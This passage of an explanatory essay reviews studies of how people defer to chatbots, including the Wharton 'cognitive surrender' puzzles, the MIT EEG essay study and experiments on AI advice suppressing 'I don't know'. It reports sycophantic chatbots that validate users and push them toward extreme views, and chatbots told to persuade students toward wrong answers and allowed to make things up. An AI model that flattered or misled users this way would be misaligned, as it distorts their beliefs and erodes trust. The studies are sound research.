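The result on follow-up questions slightly favors ChatGPT. Its users weren't simply passive, and some talked with it at length about their own height, weight and goals. ChatGPT users were also about as satisfied as Google users. Someone who wanted a meal plan more than an understanding of nutrition may well have been better off with ChatGPT.

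One participant planned to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study because "it has always been overwhelming for me to do so" alone. This case could support both views. The participant's reluctance to plan meals clearly predates the chatbot, which is consistent with the incentives view. But a search engine would have left the planning to the participant, while the chatbot made it possible to avoid it.

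### How often people open the sources

Browsing records, unlike diaries, don't depend on what people remember to write down. The Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time when Google showed no AI summary and 8% of the time when it did. Pew also found that people clicked a source cited in the summary only about 1% of the time.

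The difference is large, but even without a summary, people clicked no ordinary result after about 85% of searches. Some probably found what they needed in the short extracts under the links, and others probably changed their query or gave up. So even without AI summaries, most searches didn't lead people to read several sources carefully.

We also can't attribute the whole difference between 15% and 8% to the summaries, because Google shows them more often for long searches phrased as questions. Someone who asks how many cups are in a liter needs one number and has little reason to open a page, while someone who types the name of a bank wants to visit its website. People would probably click on fewer results after the first kind of search even without summaries.

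The small experiment in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026) avoids this problem because the same 30 people used a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. With summaries, they clicked slightly fewer results and reworded their queries slightly less often. They rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full. Their ratings of workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence all favored the summaries, but not by enough to rule out chance. Frommholz suggests that the summaries may help people decide early which results are worth reading. That is a sensible shortcut for an academic who has to read the papers anyway.

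Findings on people's wider browsing are mixed. London Business School's *How gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* reports that traditional searches fall as people turn to chatbots, and that small websites lose visitors. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, compared people who started using chatbots at different times. After adopting one, people visited more unique websites each week, and the increase lasted. They also searched more, but only briefly, around the time they started.

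This increase in browsing suggests that chatbots don't simply replace reading, but it doesn't show that people check the chatbot's answers. A person might start using a chatbot because of a new job or hobby that would have led them to new websites anyway. Chatbots may also help people start projects they would otherwise have avoided, and those projects lead to more browsing. Someone can accept every answer without checking it and still visit more websites because they are asking about more things.

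### Essays written with a brain monitor

In the most widely reported study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of mental effort in people's brain activity as they wrote. They recruited 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays on SAT prompts while wearing an EEG headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine without AI answers, and eighteen had no tool. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions.

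Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in people who wrote essays without a tool, weaker in search engine users and weakest in ChatGPT users. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

The second result is easier to interpret. People remember little of a sentence they didn't compose, much as Sparrow's participants remembered less of what they expected the computer to save. The result therefore suggests that many ChatGPT users let the tool do much of the writing. It doesn't show that their memory had changed.

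Connectivity is a more indirect measure. The researchers calculated how much the signal at one electrode helped predict the signal at another a moment later, separately for slower and faster brain waves. This can show that brain activity differed between the groups, but isn't enough on its own to show that one group was trying harder. Connectivity also varies with what people are remembering, reading or typing, and practice can make a task require less brain activity even as people get better at it.

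The three groups had different tasks. One composed an essay, another combined what it had read with its own sentences, and the third wrote prompts and edited the results. Someone doing long division on a calculator would presumably also show less brain activity related to arithmetic. That would confirm that the calculator did the division, but a recording made during the task can't show lasting harm. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe the findings as brain damage or "brain rot".

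Only the fourth session tested whether any effects carried over when people switched conditions. Eighteen people returned: nine former ChatGPT users wrote without help, and nine who had written without help used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group had in its second and third sessions. The paper interprets this as a sign of "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now leads to weaker thinking later.

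However, this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, and the researchers compared it with other people's second and third. Their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's in its first session. A lack of practice could explain both findings. To test for a carry-over effect, the study needed a group that kept writing without help in the fourth session, but it didn't have one. Even with such a group, nine people would be too few to support firm conclusions.

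Milan Stankovic and three colleagues have published a detailed comment on the study. They praise its dataset but object to the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of detail about the procedures, which makes the analysis hard to reproduce. They recommend interpreting some results more conservatively. One reason for caution is the number of possible comparisons, since 32 electrodes give about a thousand directed connections in each frequency band. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, about 50 of these would differ between two groups by chance at the usual significance threshold.

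The study therefore adds little to what simpler measures already show. Its ChatGPT users probably did less of the writing than its search engine users, which is consistent with Melumad and Yun's finding that people put less effort into their research and advice when they read AI summaries instead of search results. The evidence for a lasting effect is very weak.

### One-sided questions and agreeable answers

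People can also save effort by asking only for the answer they expect. Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky (2025) studied this habit in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, a set of 21 studies published in PNAS. People who think caffeine is unhealthy tend to search for its dangers, while those who think it is healthy tend to search for its benefits. Both groups get relevant answers that give them little reason to change their minds.

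The effect appeared with Google as well as with ChatGPT, so chatbots did not create it. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches did little to help, but changing the tool worked better. Leung and Urminsky built their own search engine and chatbot, which could answer the same narrow question with broader information. People who received the broader answers changed their beliefs more and found these answers about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

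Each view explains only part of this. The habit is old, and it persists even with a tool that only lists links. But its effect on what people believe depends on how the tool is designed, even when they phrase the question the same way and have the same reason to get it right. A chatbot could do better than a search engine here, because it can include the opposing evidence in the one answer that everybody reads.

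The nutrition diaries give some reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots do this. ChatGPT users started with a narrow question far more often than Google users, and the chatbot sometimes narrowed the search further. When one participant asked how much of each macronutrient people should eat in general, ChatGPT gave a personalized guide based on details saved from the day before. This may be what a dieter wants, but it leaves out some of what a person learning about nutrition needs to know.

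Besides answering the question as asked, a chatbot can also tell users that they are right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their opinions. After a short conversation with a validating chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the validating chatbot when they had a choice.

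The researchers also found that an agreeable chatbot's one-sided selection of facts made people more extreme and more certain, while its validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A designer could therefore keep much of the friendliness that users like and still include facts from the other side. Users may not ask for those facts, because they considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, and people who think an answer is balanced have little reason to look for what it left out.

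## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Most of the search experiments didn't control when the tool was wrong, so they provide little evidence of how many errors it caused. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, did control this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some of them wrongly. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The term "cognitive surrender" comes from this paper. The experiments are strong evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

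### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once, like the 10-shilling ball in the Nairobi experiment. In another example, from Stanford University's business school, plants on a lake double the area they cover every day and take 10 days to cover the whole lake. How long do they take to cover half of it? Many people halve the 10 and answer five days. The right answer is nine days, because the plants double from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day.

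The test measures more than how willing people are to reflect. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites several studies arguing that scores largely measure numerical or other cognitive ability. The classic questions are also so familiar that some people remember the answers. To avoid this, Shaw and Nave used seven reworded questions and had people type their answers instead of choosing from a list.

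Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had it on the page for each question and could ask it anything or ignore it. For each question, a randomly chosen hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the lake puzzle, it would have confidently explained why the answer was nine days or five.

Shaw stressed in an interview with Dolan (2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*) that people could choose whether to consult the chatbot. An experiment that shows everyone an AI's answer can't measure how often they would have asked for it.

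### Fourteen extra errors per hundred answers

In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. The others got 71.0% right on questions where the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% where it had the wrong one. They left the chat unopened on almost half of the questions, and both of their scores include those questions.

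When people opened the chat, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only cases where they had opened the chat. Across all the questions where the chatbot would have been wrong, including those where they didn't open the chat, people followed it on about 42%.

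Even 42% overstates how many errors the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. People got 54.2% of answers wrong without the chatbot and 68.5% wrong when it gave a wrong answer, so it added 14.3 errors per 100 answers. If it changed only the answers of people who followed it, they would have got about a third of those answers right on their own (14.3 ÷ 42).

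The other two-thirds are hard to interpret because Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before they opened the chat. Someone who has already settled on five days, and then reads "five days" in the chat, hasn't let the chatbot decide for them. Unusual wrong answers from the chatbot, such as seven days, would have been more revealing because few people would reach them alone.

In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third experiment, the last discussion was always about a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students discussed it with a chatbot that argued for the wrong option. Among those who hadn't learned whether the chatbot's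 earlier advice was right, 38% switched to the wrong answer when that advice had always been right, and 48% when it had always been wrong. The difference was not significant, but both rates were far above the roughly 3% that the researchers expected by chance.

A chatbot can therefore talk people out of correct answers, as well as confirm mistakes they would have made anyway. But these percentages probably overstate the danger from an ordinary assistant, because Jones and colleagues required the students to talk to the model, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to make things up.

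Access to the chatbot also made people more confident than their results justified. In the first Wharton experiment, average confidence rose 11.7 percentage points, to 77.0%. Accuracy rose only about five points, to roughly 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

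The second experiment tested whether people rely on the chatbot more when they are in a hurry. All 485 participants could use it on six of the seven questions and had to answer the remaining one, chosen at random, without it. About half had only 30 seconds per question.

On the question without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not make people open the chat more often (49.9% of questions with the limit, 53.9% without). They followed wrong advice about as often in both cases.

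In the pooled results of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13.5 points without the chatbot and by the same amount when the chatbot was right. Shaw and Nave write that an accurate chatbot "buffered" the effect of time pressure, but this is true only in the sense that people who received right answers did better than people working alone under the same time limit. People who opened the chat at least twice lost about nine points, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways.

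The time limit may also have penalized people for using the chatbot. They had to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer within 30 seconds, and the researchers counted a missed deadline as an error. People who opened the chat followed its right answers 67.4% of the time with the limit, compared with 80.3% without the limit. Some may have read the right answer but run out of time before entering it.

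### Pay and feedback together

The third experiment comes closest to testing the incentives view. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

Among people who opened the chat, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only been more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the right answers too.

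Shaw and Nave emphasize how much of the effect remained with pay and feedback. People who used the chatbot on at least two questions were far more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, and pay and feedback reduced this difference only from about 50 percentage points to 44. However, the difference is a poor measure of carelessness, because it also grows when people do better on the questions the chatbot gets right. Pay and feedback raised these users' accuracy from 26.8% to 40.6% when the chatbot was wrong and from 77.2% to 84.8% when it was right.

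People also had little chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was. It was wrong on about three of the six questions where it was available. Someone who opened the chat for half of those questions would have received only one or two wrong answers.

The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of the two made people more careful. Under the checking rule from the first section, pay raises the loss from an error, while feedback can lower a person's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. Feedback can also show people that the questions are traps. Someone who answers "five days" and learns that it is wrong will probably look harder for the catch in the next puzzle, with or without a chatbot.

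Feedback seems to have mattered a good deal. On the question without the chatbot, pay and feedback together raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. In Nairobi, a bonus of $130 instead of $1.30 raised accuracy on similar puzzles by only ten percentage points. The comparison is rough because the participants and puzzles differed, but feedback probably contributed to the larger gain, since the pay was only 20 cents and a lottery ticket, while the larger Nairobi bonus was worth a month's income.

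In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback worked without a reward for accuracy, since students earned course credit whether or not they answered correctly. Among students whose chatbot had been wrong every time, 48% of those who got no feedback followed its last piece of wrong advice, compared with 21% of those who got feedback. Feedback seemed to do less when the chatbot had been right half the time, like the one at Wharton. In two earlier experiments, which used questions the students were unsure about, 88% accepted such a chatbot's last answer without feedback and 80% with it. Feedback may help most when a tool's record is obviously bad. But rewards don't always cancel the influence of AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less ready to admit they don't know, even if the advice is wrong and they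 have an incentive to be accurate.

The third Wharton experiment combined pay and feedback, but it still allows a rough version of the comparison in the first section, which varied both the stakes and access to a chatbot. Without the chatbot, pay and feedback reduced errors from 57.6% to 35.8%, or 22 points. When the chatbot was wrong, they reduced errors from 69.3% to 54.5%, or 15 points. The fall with the chatbot was also proportionally smaller, at 21% compared with 38%. The amplification view predicts this pattern if the tool weakens the effect of incentives. But each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so chance could easily explain the seven-point difference, and the difference is less than four points in the pooled results.

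### Who followed the wrong advice

After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow wrong answers. Those with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong, but once they opened it, they followed wrong advice about as often as anyone else.

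In the pooled results, the odds of a correct answer were on average about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio was almost three times as large for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84% of people if scores follow a bell curve. It was about 17% smaller for people one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and about 31% smaller for people that far above average in fluid intelligence. Jones and colleagues also found only a modest link with need for cognition. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about four percentage points less likely to adopt the chatbot's position.

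These results only loosely fit the idea that chatbots have a larger effect on people who already dislike effortful thinking. People who like thinking hard tend to do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test anyway, so they may reject a wrong answer because they have already worked out the right one, not because they are more cautious about AI. The result for trust is also ambiguous because participants reported their trust after the test. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot for most of the test, usually without learning that it was often wrong, might well have reported more trust in AI as a result.

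### How often the chatbot has to be right

The first experiment can also be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before people do better with it than without it. Suppose people behave as they did in the experiment, and the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the questions. Their expected accuracy is then 71.0% × *p* + 31.5% × (1 − *p*). This is equal to the 45.8% they achieved alone when

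*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 ÷ 39.5 ≈ 36%

A chatbot could therefore have been wrong on up to 64% of these puzzles without harming people on average. This limit is so high because people were wrong more than half the time without help. They also ignored the chatbot on almost half the questions, which protected them from many of its errors.

The same calculation for the third experiment gives a very different result when people had pay and feedback:

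| Group | Correct without chatbot | Correct when chatbot was right | Correct when chatbot was wrong | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who received pay and feedback used the chatbot more selectively, but they also did much better without it, so it had to be more accurate to help them. The 53% figure could be off by 20 points in either direction because it depends on one question per person. Even so, the better people are at a task, the more accurate a tool must be to improve their results, unless they can tell when it is wrong.

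Real chatbots passed these thresholds on such puzzles years ago. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 150 newly written questions of this type. People got 38% right. GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, got 5% and usually gave the tempting wrong answer. Two later versions of ChatGPT got 59% and 96%, and the better one almost never gave the tempting answer. Yang and colleagues themselves tested Jev, a model that picks from listed options and doesn't hold conversations. It got 99% right, though picking from a list is easier than answering without one.

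If a chatbot was right 96% of the time and people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% without it. But they might learn to trust it more and check it less, and so miss its rare errors more often. A higher score also wouldn't show whether they were getting better at reasoning, which matters if the puzzles are homework.

The break-even figure applies only to puzzles like these. A chatbot that almost always answers trick questions correctly may still invent a reference or misread a contract. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

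### Trust, automation bias or surrender

The participants had good reason to trust the chatbot, because they didn't know that the researchers had sabotaged it. Suppose a person who gets 46% of such puzzles right uses a chatbot that gets 96% right. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the chatbot will be right about 28 times as often as the person (0.96 × 0.54 compared with 0.04 × 0.46). With the sabotaged chatbot, which was right half the time, the odds were nearly even. A participant who assumed the sabotaged chatbot was as accurate as the first one would look gullible, even though they had misjudged this particular chatbot, not how to use advice.

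Participants could have caught many of the errors. If the covered area of a lake doubles each day, it takes only a few seconds to see that a lake half covered on day five will be full on day six. But by the checking rule, skipping even this quick check can make sense when little is at stake. These experiments can't show whether skipping it is a sensible way to save effort or a bad habit, because that depends on what the same person does when more is at stake.

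Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may be optimal. In their view, surrender differs from cognitive offloading because the person stops reasoning about the task.

The experiments measured this distinction only roughly, although Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with help from the AI model Claude, calls it "conceptually sharp". When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted participants who followed it as surrendering and those who rejected it and answered correctly as offloading. By this measure, 73.2% of the cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading, while in the remaining 7.1% people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one. This counts people as surrendering even if they thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already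 made the same mistake alone. It also leaves out people who accepted a right answer without thinking, although they surrendered too by the paper's definition. To observe surrender directly, researchers would need evidence of whether people checked the answer, such as notes, calculations or follow-up questions.

There were already terms for what the experiments measured. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejected 7.3% of the right ones (under-reliance). Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from automation bias because automation bias refers to specific errors, while surrender is "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence". But they recorded specific errors on seven puzzles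 in one sitting. To show a broader disposition, they would have to find that the same people defer to AI across different tasks and over a longer time.

Automation can also have large effects without any conversation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also cites a study in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI advice. Bad advice made people less accurate regardless of the label.

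In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students adopted the wrong answer after a conversation with a chatbot, but only 17% did so after a one-line message in which "the LLM Assistant" named the same answer without giving reasons. So the students were doing more than obeying a machine. They may have weighed the chatbot's arguments and found them convincing, which is a different failure from not thinking at all. But the chatbot also succeeded more often when its opening message included flattery, which gives no reason to believe an answer. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the success.

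The fourth experiment replaced some of the chatbots with other participants, who had the same instructions to persuade. People ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. The chatbot wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. People talking to a human adviser were about equally likely to be persuaded whether they thought the adviser was a human or an AI. The chatbot's advantage therefore probably came more from the quality and length of its explanations than from deference to machines.

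If so, surrender to AI may be much like deferring to a knowledgeable friend. The tools could still increase such deference, because few people have a friend like that available for every question. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the novelty as being able to defer "on any question, at any moment". That concerns what is available to people, and it can be true without a new kind of thinking. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that deferring to others is often rational, but that people must do it critically for it to serve its purpose, because they must be able to tell when deference is appropriate and when it is excessive.

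## Questions people could decline to answer

Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers, but outside a laboratory people can also say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro mainly measured how often people chose this third option. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Three of the experiments varied access to AI and the stakes separately, as the comparison in the first section requires. People with AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even when wrong answers cost them money.

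### Film details that few people write about

Each participant received the same six questions about visual details in films. These included which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose such details because chatbots tend to get them wrong. Following AI advice is usually sensible, and people who answer more questions with a good chatbot may simply have learned the answers. Few people write online about the color of a cartoon turtle, so a model trained mostly on text tends to make one up. The model in the experiments, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers used it because it was easy to build into their survey, and they never showed participants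 its name.

Better-known models did better when the researchers tried them in July 2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all correctly answered that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears her braids around her head like a crown. None correctly identified Monica's vehicle, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was the bus, and Claude's was a Toyota Auris it had found in an online database of film cars.

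The paper argues that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation can't explain why people with AI declined to answer less often. This is only partly right, because these people, like Shaw and Nave's participants, didn't know that the researchers had arranged for the advice to be bad. Someone whose usual chatbot answers correctly about Agatha's braids has some reason to believe a similar tool about a pirate ship.

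### "I don't know" almost disappears

In Study 1a, some of the 314 participants, chosen at random, could send each question to the model before answering. People without this option declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed anyone who asked for advice one of three recorded replies to that question, picked at random. People without the AI option declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

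People can decline to answer with or without a chatbot, so declining allows a fair comparison between the groups, but it doesn't always show careful thought. Two of the researchers classified the answers by hand and counted blank answers and random typing as declining, along with "I don't know". They counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer. In these first two studies a wrong answer had no penalty, so leaving a blank was the easiest response for a bored participant. If the same person copied an answer from the AI instead, they replaced one shortcut with another, as the incentives view would predict. The paper doesn't report how many of the declined answers were low-effort blanks or random typing.

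Across the later studies, people who had nothing at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and only 9.2% with it. Participants' boredom can't explain this drop. If people had used AI only to fill in blanks, the share of correct answers would have stayed the same or risen slightly. Some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In Study 3, wrong answers rose from 41 to 88 per 100 questions. On balance, about 30 of the 47 extra errors replaced declined answers and about 17 replaced correct ones.

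The AI's recorded replies suggest that most people copied them. By the researchers' marking, one of the 18 replies was correct (a green turtle). Another described white football uniforms with dark blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white" as an answer to that question. Someone who copied every reply would have got between 6% and 11% of the questions right. The groups with AI and no stakes got between 7% and 11%.

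Each participant saw only one of the three replies to a question. The animal on the pirate ship was a boar in one reply, a crocodile in another and a wolf in the third, so anyone who had seen all three would have had good reason to doubt them.

They also find the deference striking because people usually give too little weight to advice. In the research they cite, people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's. But that comparison assumes people have an estimate of their own, and many participants probably had no idea what color the turtle was. The lost correct answers are better evidence of excessive deference.

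None of the five studies included advice from another source, such as a stranger or a search engine, so they can't show that the effect is specific to AI. Human advisers also persuaded many of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments. People might have declined just as rarely if they had seen the wrong answer written on a card. This limitation matters less for the amplification view, which is about what the tools make easy.

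### Ten cents for a right answer

Studies 2 to 4 had 812, 843 and 853 participants. In each, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups, with or without AI advice and with or without money at stake. Those with money at stake earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 2, everyone also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

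| Study and outcome | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2, correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3, correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4, correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In Study 2, stakes had no significant effect on how often people declined to answer. The researchers suspected that rating their confidence had encouraged people to guess, and that some had forgotten the payment rule, which appeared only at the start. For Study 3, they dropped the ratings and showed the rule with every question. Stakes then raised the rate of declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. The measure is also sensitive to changes between studies, since people without AI or stakes declined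 the same six questions from 17% to 44% of the time.

Participants also asked for advice less often when money was at stake. In Study 2, the average fell from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9. In Study 3, it fell from 5.3 to 4.5.

Before running the studies, the researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining. This would have been an interaction of the kind described in the first section and strong support for the amplification view, but none of the three studies found it. On average, stakes increased declining by about six percentage points without AI and about four with it. The pooled margin of error on that difference is about four points, so the studies could have missed a moderate interaction. The results don't support the prediction in proportional terms either. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes had a proportionally larger effect with AI, because a rise from 1%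 to 7% is sevenfold while one from 35% to 39% is small.

So AI access and stakes seem to have largely independent effects on how often people decline to answer. This counts against the strong form of the incentives view, which predicts that people with a chatbot will become about as careful as everyone else once they have something to lose. In Study 3, the gap in declining between people with and without AI was large whether or not there were stakes, as the amplification view predicts: 30 percentage points without stakes and 33 with them. People do respond to rewards, as the incentives view holds, and the studies give no evidence that AI makes them respond less.

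The accuracy results give slightly more support to the incentives view. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes didn't improve accuracy for people without AI, but they made those with AI more accurate and closed about a third of the gap between the groups. In Study 2, they closed less than a tenth of it. The pattern in Studies 3 and 4 makes sense if people can't recall the color of a turtle by trying harder, much as the students in Nairobi couldn't solve the medical problem by spending longer on it. People with bad advice, though, can do better by ignoring it. They may also have looked up the answer elsewhere, but the researchers didn't record whether they did.

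### What the advice cost

The paper doesn't report how much people earned, but its figures allow an estimate for Study 2. The Methods section defines correctness as how often a person answered correctly, but doesn't specify whether declined questions count toward the total. They almost certainly do. Otherwise anyone who declined all six questions would have had no score and couldn't have been included, but the analysis includes all 812 participants.

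Average earnings per question were therefore:

10 cents × (share of answers right − share of answers wrong)

With money at stake, people without AI got 33.4% of questions right, declined 21.1% and got 45.5% wrong, losing an average of 1.2 cents per question. People with AI got 17.3% right, declined 1.8% and got 80.9% wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Over six questions, people without AI lost about 7 cents and people with it lost about 38 cents, which is close to the entire base payment of £0.30. In Studies 3 and 4, people without AI lost less than a cent per question and people with it lost about six.

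Both groups would have done better by declining every question. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People without AI answered 79% of the questions and got 42% of those answers right, so chatbots don't explain why this group answered too often. People with AI answered 98% of the questions and got only 18% of those answers right.

The confidence ratings help explain why. When money was at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 37.7, close to the 33.4% of questions they got right. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant a 73.5% chance of being right, they expected to gain 4.7 cents per question by answering. In the checking rule from the first section, they had the wrong value of *q*, the probability that the answer is correct, so they may have cared about the money even though they lost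 it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that reading a fluent reply lowers people's threshold for answering, so that they respond when they would otherwise have felt too unsure. But when confidence more than doubles, people will decline less even if their threshold doesn't change. To show that the threshold moved, the researchers would need to check whether, among equally confident people, those with AI were still more willing to answer. They accept that they can't use their data to distinguish a change in the threshold from greater trust in the AI.

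When nothing was at stake, people had no financial reason to decline, since a wrong answer and a blank one paid the same. Someone in that group who repeated the AI's guess about a pirate ship lost no money by it, and might have felt this was more helpful than writing nothing. The results from the groups with stakes are therefore better evidence of bad judgment, even though the differences are similar in size.

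Ten cents is very little money, and a question about Agatha's hair has no bearing on anyone's work or health. The researchers acknowledge that larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have a larger effect. There is some reason to expect this. Raising the bonus a hundredfold in Nairobi did little where people lacked the right method, but people don't need a method or any knowledge to decline a question, and anyone who starts to doubt the advice can write "I don't know" within seconds.

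### Advice that appears unasked

In the earlier studies, participants had to click for advice, and people who ask for an answer may feel obliged to use it. In Study 4, one of the recorded replies appeared automatically beside every question, much as an AI summary appears above search results. People again rarely declined to answer when they had advice. With nothing at stake, they declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it. With stakes, they declined 39% and 7%.

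The effect therefore doesn't depend on a decision to consult the AI. It was about as large as in Study 3. People in that study had asked for advice on almost nine questions in ten when nothing was at stake, so automatic advice could make a difference on only the few remaining questions.

Study 4 also helps explain how stakes improved accuracy. In the earlier studies, people with money at stake might have done better only because they requested the bad advice less often. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid it, and the stakes still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, so some people must have read the advice and rejected it. Even with money at stake, people who saw the advice got only about half as many answers right as people who had never seen any.

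This is a concern for anyone designing search pages or office software, where suggestions often appear before the user has formed an opinion, but it applies most directly to wrong suggestions. The researchers say the main open question is how people would respond to advice that was usually right, which nobody in these experiments received. With a reliable tool, people would probably decline even less often, and answering would usually be the right choice.

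### Some models decline far more than others

Marcoccia and colleagues also blame the tool itself. They write that a language model must always produce an output and doesn't suspend judgment when it lacks knowledge, so people who delegate to one may fail to suspend judgment as well. But the output can be "I don't know", and models differ enormously in how often they give that answer.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, presented a test of this difference in *AA-Omniscience*. The test's current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer without tools such as web search. Models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones and keep the same score when they decline. Marcoccia and colleagues scored people in almost the same way.

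The company also reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)

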